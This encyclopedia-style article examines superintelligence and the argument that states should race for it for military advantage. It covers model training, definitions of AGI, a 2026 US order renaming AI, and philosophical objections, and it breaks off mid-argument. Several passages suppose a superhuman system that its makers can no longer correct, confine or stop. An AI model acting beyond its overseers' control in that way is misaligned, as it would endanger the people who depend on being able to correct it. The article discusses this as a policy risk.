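# Artificial intelligence beyond the smartest humans, and its use as a case for seeking military advantage

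## The claim and the argument built on it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including science, engineering and strategy. Nobody has built one, but many researchers expect that somebody will. Some officials and strategists, mostly American, also make a military argument that the first state to have such a system could dominate all the others, so their own state has to be first. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to a system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject often treat AGI as the last stage before superintelligence.

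Mathematicians and computer scientists have predicted since the early 1950s that machines could become more intelligent than the smartest humans. The use of this prediction to argue for seeking military advantage is much more recent. That argument also depends on claims about weapons, rivals and whether the machines would obey, and any of these could be wrong even if the prediction is right.

### How developers make and run a model

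Most of the AI systems in this debate are large neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of simple calculations, mainly multiplications and additions, whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish.

To train a language model, developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, if the text is "the capital of France is", the network might give "Paris" a probability of 2%. Because "Paris" comes next in the real text, the training program adjusts each parameter slightly to raise that probability. After trillions of such corrections, the network predicts text well. It also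 learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help with prediction.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task many times, and an automatic check scores each attempt. In a programming exercise, for example, the check is whether the code passes its tests. Where no such check exists, human raters or another model score the attempts. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but they do not specify the model's behaviour directly. They find out what a new model can do largely by testing it, which is one reason why control is an open question.

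*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes at least a decade in which AI performance has steadily improved with more data and computing power. Computing power, or compute, here means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, then needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One advanced chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 380 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would take about two weeks, so rivals in AI quickly end up competing for chips, data centres and electricity.

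Training produces a file of parameters, and whoever holds the file can load it onto as many more chips as they can get. In the example, the ten thousand chips processed more than 8 million tokens a second during training. If they later generated text at only a tenth of that speed, they could run some 40,000 copies of the model at 20 tokens a second each, which is faster than people talk. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AIs able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than humans, as well as more powerful.

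A copy can also work as an agent, which means that a program runs it in a loop to complete a task. The program gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes the next step, and the program carries it out and feeds the result back as new text. This repeats until the job is done. Developers can run thousands of agents at once, give each a piece of a larger task and let them exchange messages. A state with a superhuman model would therefore have a workforce, and much of the military argument depends on what that workforce could invent.

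### From Turing to Bostrom

In a lecture in Manchester around 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said he saw no reason for machines to stop at the human level. He expected that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities and eventually take control.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, would build better machines and lead to an "intelligence explosion." Good called the first such machine the last invention that people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Retellings often omit this condition. The quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* ends just before it, though the page includes Good's remark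 that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was urging speed for humanity's sake, with no particular state in mind.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added rivalry to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought governments could not prevent it even if they were all in deadly fear of it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The modern case for racing combines this claim with a second one, that the winner could control the machine, which Vinge did not believe. He thought confining a superhuman machine was impractical, and he expected that any built-in rules strict enough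 to be safe would make the machine weaker, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom framed the issue as one of power. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), which summarized his book when it came out, compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. Humans, however, have the advantage of moving first. One chapter of Bostrom's book is titled "Decisive Strategic Advantage?", his term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Strategists have since adopted the term, often without presenting it as a question.

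### The military argument in six premises

Defenders of the military argument seldom list everything that it assumes. In full it runs as follows.

1. People can build a system smarter than the smartest humans.
2. It may come soon enough to matter to decisions that governments make now.
3. The first state to have it would gain decisive military power.
4. A state that tries can get there first and keep its lead.
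5. A rival will build it if this state does not.
6. The state could control what it builds.

Conclusion: the state should pursue it as fast as it can.

The argument depends on each premise. If the system is half a century away, a government can leave the matter to its successors. If it brings no decisive power, a state that comes second loses money and prestige but not its independence. If spies can copy its parameters a week after training ends, a lead is worth very little. If no rival is building one, the state can take its time. And if nobody can control the system, the winner has endangered itself.

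Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known statement of the argument in June 2024. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," he wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He added that China was still a contender and that the survival of the free world would be at stake.

Aschenbrenner, unusually, took a position on nearly all of the premises. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI, and their military value to come from a massive acceleration of all science and technology. He was least confident about keeping a lead and about control. He thought American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the parameters. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational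 Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that, without better barriers, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. The value of winning depends on getting superhuman systems to do what their makers intend, which he rated as difficult but "probably doable".

The argument needs all six premises to hold at once. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A defender of racing can answer that 26% is plenty when national survival is at stake. This is a fair point about decisions under uncertainty, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. But on the same numbers, the chance that the first five premises hold and control fails is 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or about 7%. The racing state is then four times as likely to win a controlled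 victory as to build a machine that its makers can no longer correct or stop. The defender may reply that a rival would have built that machine anyway. That reply depends mostly on premise 5, and a rival's plans may depend on whether it sees the other side racing.

One can accept premise 1 and still reject the conclusion, and people do so for different reasons. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, grants for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already here. But it concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would have to apply the technology at a bearable cost and could sometimes fail to turn it into dominance.

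Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. If both sides believe it, each has reason to fear the other's success and perhaps to act before it comes, so a race makes war between great powers more likely. They argue that a race also makes loss of control and damage to liberal democracy at home more likely. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, similarly told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, argues instead that the free world must win the race to AGI and must also avert the existential risks that would remain for any winner.

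### The case for ordinary military AI

Armed forces already use AI that is nowhere near superhuman in general. Software picks out possible targets in drone footage, forecasts which spare parts a unit will need, and keeps drones on course when the enemy jams their radio links. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that, according to the US intelligence community's threat assessment of March 2026, AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. New Kerala's *Pentagon Overhaul*, an account of a congressional hearing, reports that American defence planners draw similar lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East. At the hearing, lawmakers worried about oversight of autonomous weapons, and officials insisted that humans remained central to the use of force.

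A defence ministry can argue for such systems without any of the six premises. It has to show that a system works, that it is worth its price and that soldiers can use it lawfully. These are ordinary procurement questions that can be answered through trials and battlefield experience, but the answers provide very little information about superintelligence. A drone that finds its target despite jamming is no evidence that a machine will outthink the best physicists, or that a state could control such a machine.

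The two cases also call for different purchases. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* argues that the US military needs models that are tested, certified and built into working systems, not the best frontier model (a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* likewise expects adoption to decide the military contest between the United States and China.

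The two sides differ most clearly over how much a short lead matters. Estimates in The Cipher Brief put Chinese open models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. The magazine considers this gap effectively meaningless for ordinary military purposes, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might see the same few months as decisive. The size of the gap doesn't settle the disagreement, because both readings depend on what one expects the next models to do.

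The two cases overlap in practice, since the same chips and often the same models serve both purposes, and politicians rarely say which case they are making. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026 that there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports him adding that the United States cannot pause because China won't. These statements are premises 3 and 5 almost word for word, but Bessent was talking about "AI", which covers supply software as well as superintelligence. Stakes so extreme make sense for a machine that could neutralise every other weapon, but are hard to justify for better logistics.

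Beall's testimony shows how a person can separate the claim about superintelligence from the argument for seeking military advantage. He described two races with China, one commercial and military, the other for superintelligence. He wanted the United States to dominate the first, and he urged Congress to remove the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from soldiers and intelligence officers. On superintelligence, he recommended a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if the two governments could find adequate means of verification.

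## What surpassing the smartest humans would mean

The military argument assumes a machine smarter than the smartest humans, but its proponents rarely explain how anyone would recognise one. Researchers have proposed several thresholds under different names. These differ in whether they compare the machine with an ordinary worker or the best living scientist, and in whether they count only mental work or also physical work such as plumbing and surgery. The choice matters to a defence ministry because a machine with little military use could pass one of these thresholds. A machine could also be dangerous without passing any of them.

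### Artificial general intelligence

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) traces the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. Computer scientists took up the term a few years later with a milder meaning, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform all human cognitive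 skills better than the smartest humans, which most other writers would call superintelligence.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system, at Level 1, does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and an "Exceptional" the 99th. At Level 5, "Superhuman", the system outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It doesn't need to have a body or be deployed.

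Morris and colleagues do not provide a test for their levels. They do not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme grades performance finely but treats generality as either "narrow" or "general". The two propose a graded scale for generality as well in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

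Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) came closer to a usable test in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". Their measure comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on over a century of test results. Ten abilities are worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system with all 100 points is an AGI. Full marks require mastery in every area, which is a high bar for a person too. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 points and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

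A high total score can hide a zero in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would have a form of amnesia. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) questions whether such a system is generally intelligent, and notes that many current models use very long inputs or outside databases to imitate lasting memory.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the score is an arithmetic mean, and the choice of mean matters a lot. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the shares of available points earned in each ability, the arithmetic mean is (s₁ + … + s₁₀)/10, which gives GPT-5 57%. The geometric mean, (s₁ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10), gives it 0%, because one factor is zero. The geometric mean heavily penalizes amnesia, but it would also give zero to a brilliant person who is deaf.

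According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition doesn't specify whether a system must work autonomously or only perform well when a person prompts it. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to run a project by itself.

### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers usually cover high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used the same wording and also included a similar question about machines that could do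 any occupation better and more cheaply.

This standard is strict: HLMI has not been reached if a person can still do even one task better or more cheaply, and the tasks include bricklaying and nursing. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) used a much lower standard, asking about HLMI that performs at least as well as a typical human. Two surveys that give dates for HLMI can therefore be about quite different machines.

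HLMI also differs from superintelligence. A fleet of robots and programs that did every job slightly better and more cheaply than people would be HLMI even if none of them was exceptionally intelligent. A machine that surpassed every physicist would not qualify if it could not do manual work or cost more to run than a physics department. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the overlap by calling the economic idea "Replacement AI".

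### Superintelligence and its three forms

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to "greatly" exceed human ability. A machine that only slightly outperformed the best human at every mental task would not meet that definition, but it would reach the DeepMind scale's Level 5, which Morris and colleagues call "Artificial Superintelligence".

One of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom distinguishes is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do the work of a 40-year career in about 15 days. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as many. But this compares individual components, and a brain runs billions of neurons at once.

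A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, so numerous and well organised that together they vastly outperform any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees. A developer with a human-level model could approach the speed and collective forms by buying more chips, but would need a better model for the quality form.

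The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Definition | Compared with | How many tasks | Physical tasks | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter (AGI) | "humans" | most economically valuable work | unclear | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues (Competent AGI) | median skilled adult | most, share left open | not required | not mentioned | only through the percentile |
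| Hendrycks and colleagues (AGI) | highly proficient, well-educated adult | all ten abilities | excluded | not mentioned | 4 points of 100, for not inventing facts |
| HLMI | human workers | every task | included | must be cheaper | implied by "better" |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | "humans" | virtually all domains of interest | not required | not mentioned | not mentioned |

### Four hard cases

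The simplest case is Stockfish, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Morris and colleagues rate it superhuman but narrow. It can't write a letter, so it meets none of the definitions in the table. Narrow systems can still matter a great deal in war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "Cyberwarfare AI" that could run sophisticated campaigns against energy grids or defence networks, and they point out that such strategically relevant systems can arrive before AGI.

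A large company already does things that no person can, such as designing and building an airliner. It doesn't count as Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, which must far exceed anything that exists now, or as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires the machines to be unaided. Morris and colleagues put Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, at Level 0, as general but not AI.

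The example of the company also shows a weakness in the phrase "smarter than the smartest humans", which compares a machine with individuals rather than organizations. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb. A state that wants to dominate a rival has to outdo the rival's laboratories, arms makers and general staff together. One machine slightly smarter than the smartest person might not be enough for that, though many thousands of copies might be.

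Suppose next that someone runs a copy of an average person's mind a thousand times faster than the original. Bostrom would call this speed superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count it as AGI unless it also mastered the other nine abilities, since speed earns at most 10 points. Its rating on the DeepMind ladder would depend on the time limit. The copy would beat everyone in a one-hour exam, but if its rivals could take as long as they liked, its rating would depend on how much an average mind can learn with centuries to study. Whether it counts as HLMI would also depend on how much it costs to run. The definitions diverge here because nobody knows how far time can replace talent. A thousand years of ordinary thought would probably produce excellent logistics plans, but it is much less clear whether it would produce the theory of relativity.

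The last case, a model that is brilliant at mathematics but fails at long office work, more closely resembles existing systems. Preparing a department's annual budget might take a clerk three weeks of chasing late figures, noticing inconsistencies and remembering what somebody promised on the first day. If the job has 100 steps, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time but never corrects its mistakes, it finishes without an error in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰).

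Such a model is not HLMI, and it is superintelligence only if office work doesn't count as a "domain of interest". Under the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues, it gets at most 10 points for its mathematics. Its place on the DeepMind ladder depends on how many other tasks resemble the budget. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, is unusual in explicitly requiring AGI to be as reliable as people, as well as equally resourceful. The distinction matters in practice to an armed force because the model's mathematics might help to design a weapon, but it would do a staff officer's office work poorly.

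### One current model against the definitions

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, has a similarly uneven record. QbitAI reported that month that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. It scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic fields.

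A third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Humans solve every game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

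Astra is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It is far better at mathematics than most people, but even a score of 99.9% on games that humans solve completely only matches them. It also isn't HLMI, because it can't lay bricks. The gap between the two harnesses raises another problem with the definition of HLMI, which requires "unaided machines" but leaves unclear whether helpful software around a model counts as part of the machine.

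The two definitions of AGI are harder to apply. Morris and colleagues rank systems by their percentile among skilled adults, and none of these three scores is a percentile. Astra would surely rank high in mathematics. It would qualify as "Competent AGI" if it reached the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but the scheme doesn't provide the list of tasks needed to judge this.

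Astra's results add surprisingly little to the score of its predecessor, GPT-5, on the ten-ability test. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a better FrontierMath result can't raise the total. ARC-style puzzles fall under reasoning about new problems, where GPT-5 had 7 of the 10 points, so perfect reasoning would add only 3. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 39 were in memory, vision, hearing and speed, which the three tests barely examine. Astra may well have gained points in those areas, but its mathematics and puzzle scores can't show whether it did.

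Chen and colleagues claimed in *Nature* in 2026 that human-level AI is already here. The claim is plausible if "human-level" means roughly as good as a capable individual at most mental tasks. One point in its favour, made by Morris and colleagues, is that individual people are also inconsistent across tasks, and we still regard them as generally intelligent. They add that once a system has passed a broad enough set of tests, including newly invented ones, any remaining failure may be too unusual to matter in practice.

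The usual reply is that test scores don't show general competence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that companies sometimes train on material close to the test itself, so evaluators should rephrase the questions and see whether the score holds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

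These objections weaken the evidence for the claim, but they don't show that it is false. Chollet's argument is somewhat weaker when a model does well on games designed to be unfamiliar, as Astra did, but it holds up better for work that lasts weeks and has no answer key. Either way, human-level AI would not satisfy premise 1, which is about a machine beyond the smartest humans.

### "Super Intelligence" in American law

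Since September 2026 the United States government has used "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, not only for systems that would surpass the smartest humans. Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. It doesn't require anyone to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the order, describes it as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

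The order's opening section praises frontier systems that "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but its legal definition of "Super Intelligence" doesn't require a system to do that or to surpass any human. Section 3 gives the term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), part of a January 2021 law from the 2020 defence authorisation cycle. A legal commentary on Mondaq paraphrases that definition as a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. On that reading, "Super Intelligence" includes the chess program Stockfish and software that forecasts which spare parts a unit will need.

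Six days before the order, Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. The older meaning survives in the press and in Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), from 4 December, uses "superintelligence" for models that exceed human-level intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which concerns machines beyond human control. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the official term more aspirational than accurate.

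The confusion could mislead foreign analysts. If the Pentagon announced a "Super Intelligence" programme, it might be buying navigation software for drones, but an analyst who knew only Bostrom's meaning could take the announcement as a bid for a machine that would dominate every rival. Analysts could also mistake a real attempt to build such a machine for something routine, because officials might use the same term for a chatbot that fills in forms.

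The immediate domestic effects are mostly clerical. The Mondaq commentary expects the new term to appear in solicitations and guidance, and advises contractors to check whether the requirements behind it have changed. It also warns that terminology could conflict if state laws and industry standards keep the old term. A new federal definition could have larger effects, because many procurement rules rely on the current one.

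The order anticipates such a change. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit draft legislation with a definition that reflects the capabilities praised in the opening section. The press does not seem to have reported a draft by 4 December, but Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since the order only requires him to submit it to the president.

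Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that on the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) found that neither the White House nor the SEC would immediately give details. A binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" keeps the existing statutory definition of AI until a later presidential action or an act of Congress replaces it.

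## Whether machines can surpass the best human minds

Premise 1 of the military argument is that people can build a system smarter than the smartest humans. It is only a claim about what is possible in principle, so someone who expects the work to take 500 years can accept it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the case step by step so that opponents could see exactly which steps they would have to deny.

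### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises.

1. AI will one day exist.
2. Once it does, AI+ will follow.
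3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++.

Conclusion: AI++ will one day exist.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps humans or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if it covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Under the narrow definition, the argument would be wrong if people tried for centuries, in peace and with plenty of money, and still couldn't create superintelligence.

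One of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI starts from biology. The brain, like every other organ, seems to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws. A computer that simulated those parts closely enough would behave roughly like a person. Engineers could build such an emulation without understanding how thought works, provided they could measure the brain in enough detail. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could behave just like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A defence ministry would presumably do the same, since a missile's performance doesn't depend on whether its designer was conscious.

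His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. They might even copy evolution's method by producing many variants of a program, keeping the best and repeating. An opponent can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck. This is a serious reply because, however rare such luck is, intelligent beings exist only on planets that had it. Human existence therefore shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but it is poor evidence of how hard such intelligence is to create.

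The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it doesn't make children more intelligent. Emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect copy of an average brain has average intelligence. Machine learning and artificial evolution look easier to extend, because developers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent of this step has to argue that humans are at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or that our ability to build minds happens to stop at exactly our own level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit.

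Premise 1 of the military argument requires only AI+. The further step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers can make proportionately more intelligent machines. How fast machines would take that step is a separate question.

### Neurons and chips

Bostrom gives a physical reason to think that machines could exceed the human level. Besides the ten-million-fold gap between a neuron's firing rate and a chip's clock rate, he compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, whereas light can carry them between chips at up to 300 million metres a second. Signal speed limits how large a mind can be and still work as a unit. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be up to about 60 centimetres across and a machine up to about 1,500 kilometres.

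Skull size is a tighter limit on human brains in practice. A skull holds just under 100 billion neurons, while a developer can keep adding warehouses full of chips. Machines are also far easier to copy than people, because a trained model is a file, whereas raising and training another physicist takes about 25 years.

The brain is far from the physical limits on speed, size and communication, but a faster or larger machine wouldn't necessarily think better. Desktop chips reached a billion cycles a second in 2000, when no program could hold a sensible conversation, and an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours. The comparison also leaves out the brain's energy efficiency, as it runs on about 20 watts. In 2010, Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware.

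The hardware gap matters most once a program can think roughly as well as a person. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, but a million fast copies of a good engineer might put a rival at the same disadvantage as a more intelligent program would.

### Gödel's theorem

Critics of premise 1 disagree about what would stop machines from surpassing the best human minds. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of objection to language models. Some critics hold that no computer can do what minds do. Others think a computer could do it but would take impossibly long, or that it could never learn how from a feasible amount of data.

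The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1959 that no computer can match a human mathematician. He relied on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". Proving the sentence would make it false, so a consistent system can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true. Lucas reasoned that a computer is a formal system, so every computer has such a sentence, which it can't prove but a mathematician can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and proposed that the brain uses a quantum process that no computer can carry out.

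Most logicians and philosophers think the argument fails, though they disagree about where. A common reply is that the mathematician must know that the system is consistent to see that the sentence is true. Nobody knows this about a program with hundreds of billions of parameters, and people are hardly consistent themselves. The machine can also prove that if its system is consistent, the sentence is true, which is often all the mathematician knows.

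Critics have also applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than he is.

Chalmers adds that the argument would not rule out AI+ even if it were sound, because the machine need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical system, so if it depends on a special quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same process. The argument would also matter little in practice, because a machine that was worse than people only at recognising its own Gödel sentence could still outdo them in physics, engineering and strategy.

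### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They reason that a computer runs algorithms and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can supply an adequate model of it. They think nobody can do this for the human mind, because it is what they call a complex system and science has only partial models of such systems. A complex system, in their sense, exchanges energy with its surroundings, keeps evolving and behaves differently in each new context.

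Ergodicity is a central term in Landgrebe and Smith's argument. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one case equals the average over all cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that is not ergodic, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all possible gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss leave him with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had. If every gambler starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is more than $13,000, but a typical gambler has about 52 cents, so data on the whole group would badly mislead him about his own future.

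A related weakness of machine learning is that a program will do well on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because conversations and societies keep producing situations unlike earlier ones.

Defenders of AI often answer that the brain obeys physical laws, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith also reject anything non-physical in the mind. They argue that nobody could ever know its dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. An exact simulation would need the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as everything in the environment that affects them.

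This is a fair warning about emulation, though Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour, which probably require much less detail than the state of every particle. The objection is weaker against machines that are not meant to model a brain. The chess program Stockfish beats grandmasters without modelling any of them, and evolution produced intelligence without equations for it.

The point about changing situations applies to people too. A diplomat in a new kind of crisis can draw only on the past, and this crisis doesn't come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If diplomats sometimes cope, learning from an unrepresentative past can be enough. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people cope because they are complex systems themselves. That may be true, but it would show only that there is one way to cope in nature, and engineers may find another. They accept that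 partial models, including language models, run well on computers. It remains unclear how much human work such models could eventually cover.

### An attempted proof

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof that creating human-like or human-level AI is intractable, meaning possible in principle but not in any realistic amount of time. In the proof, an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build a human-like AI from data about human behaviour. The data consist of error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

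The task is to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the ones that people might show in situation s. The program's probability of choosing one of these has to be at least

|B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) can be small, but as situations get longer it can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program needs to do only a little better. The engineer doesn't even have to succeed on every attempt.

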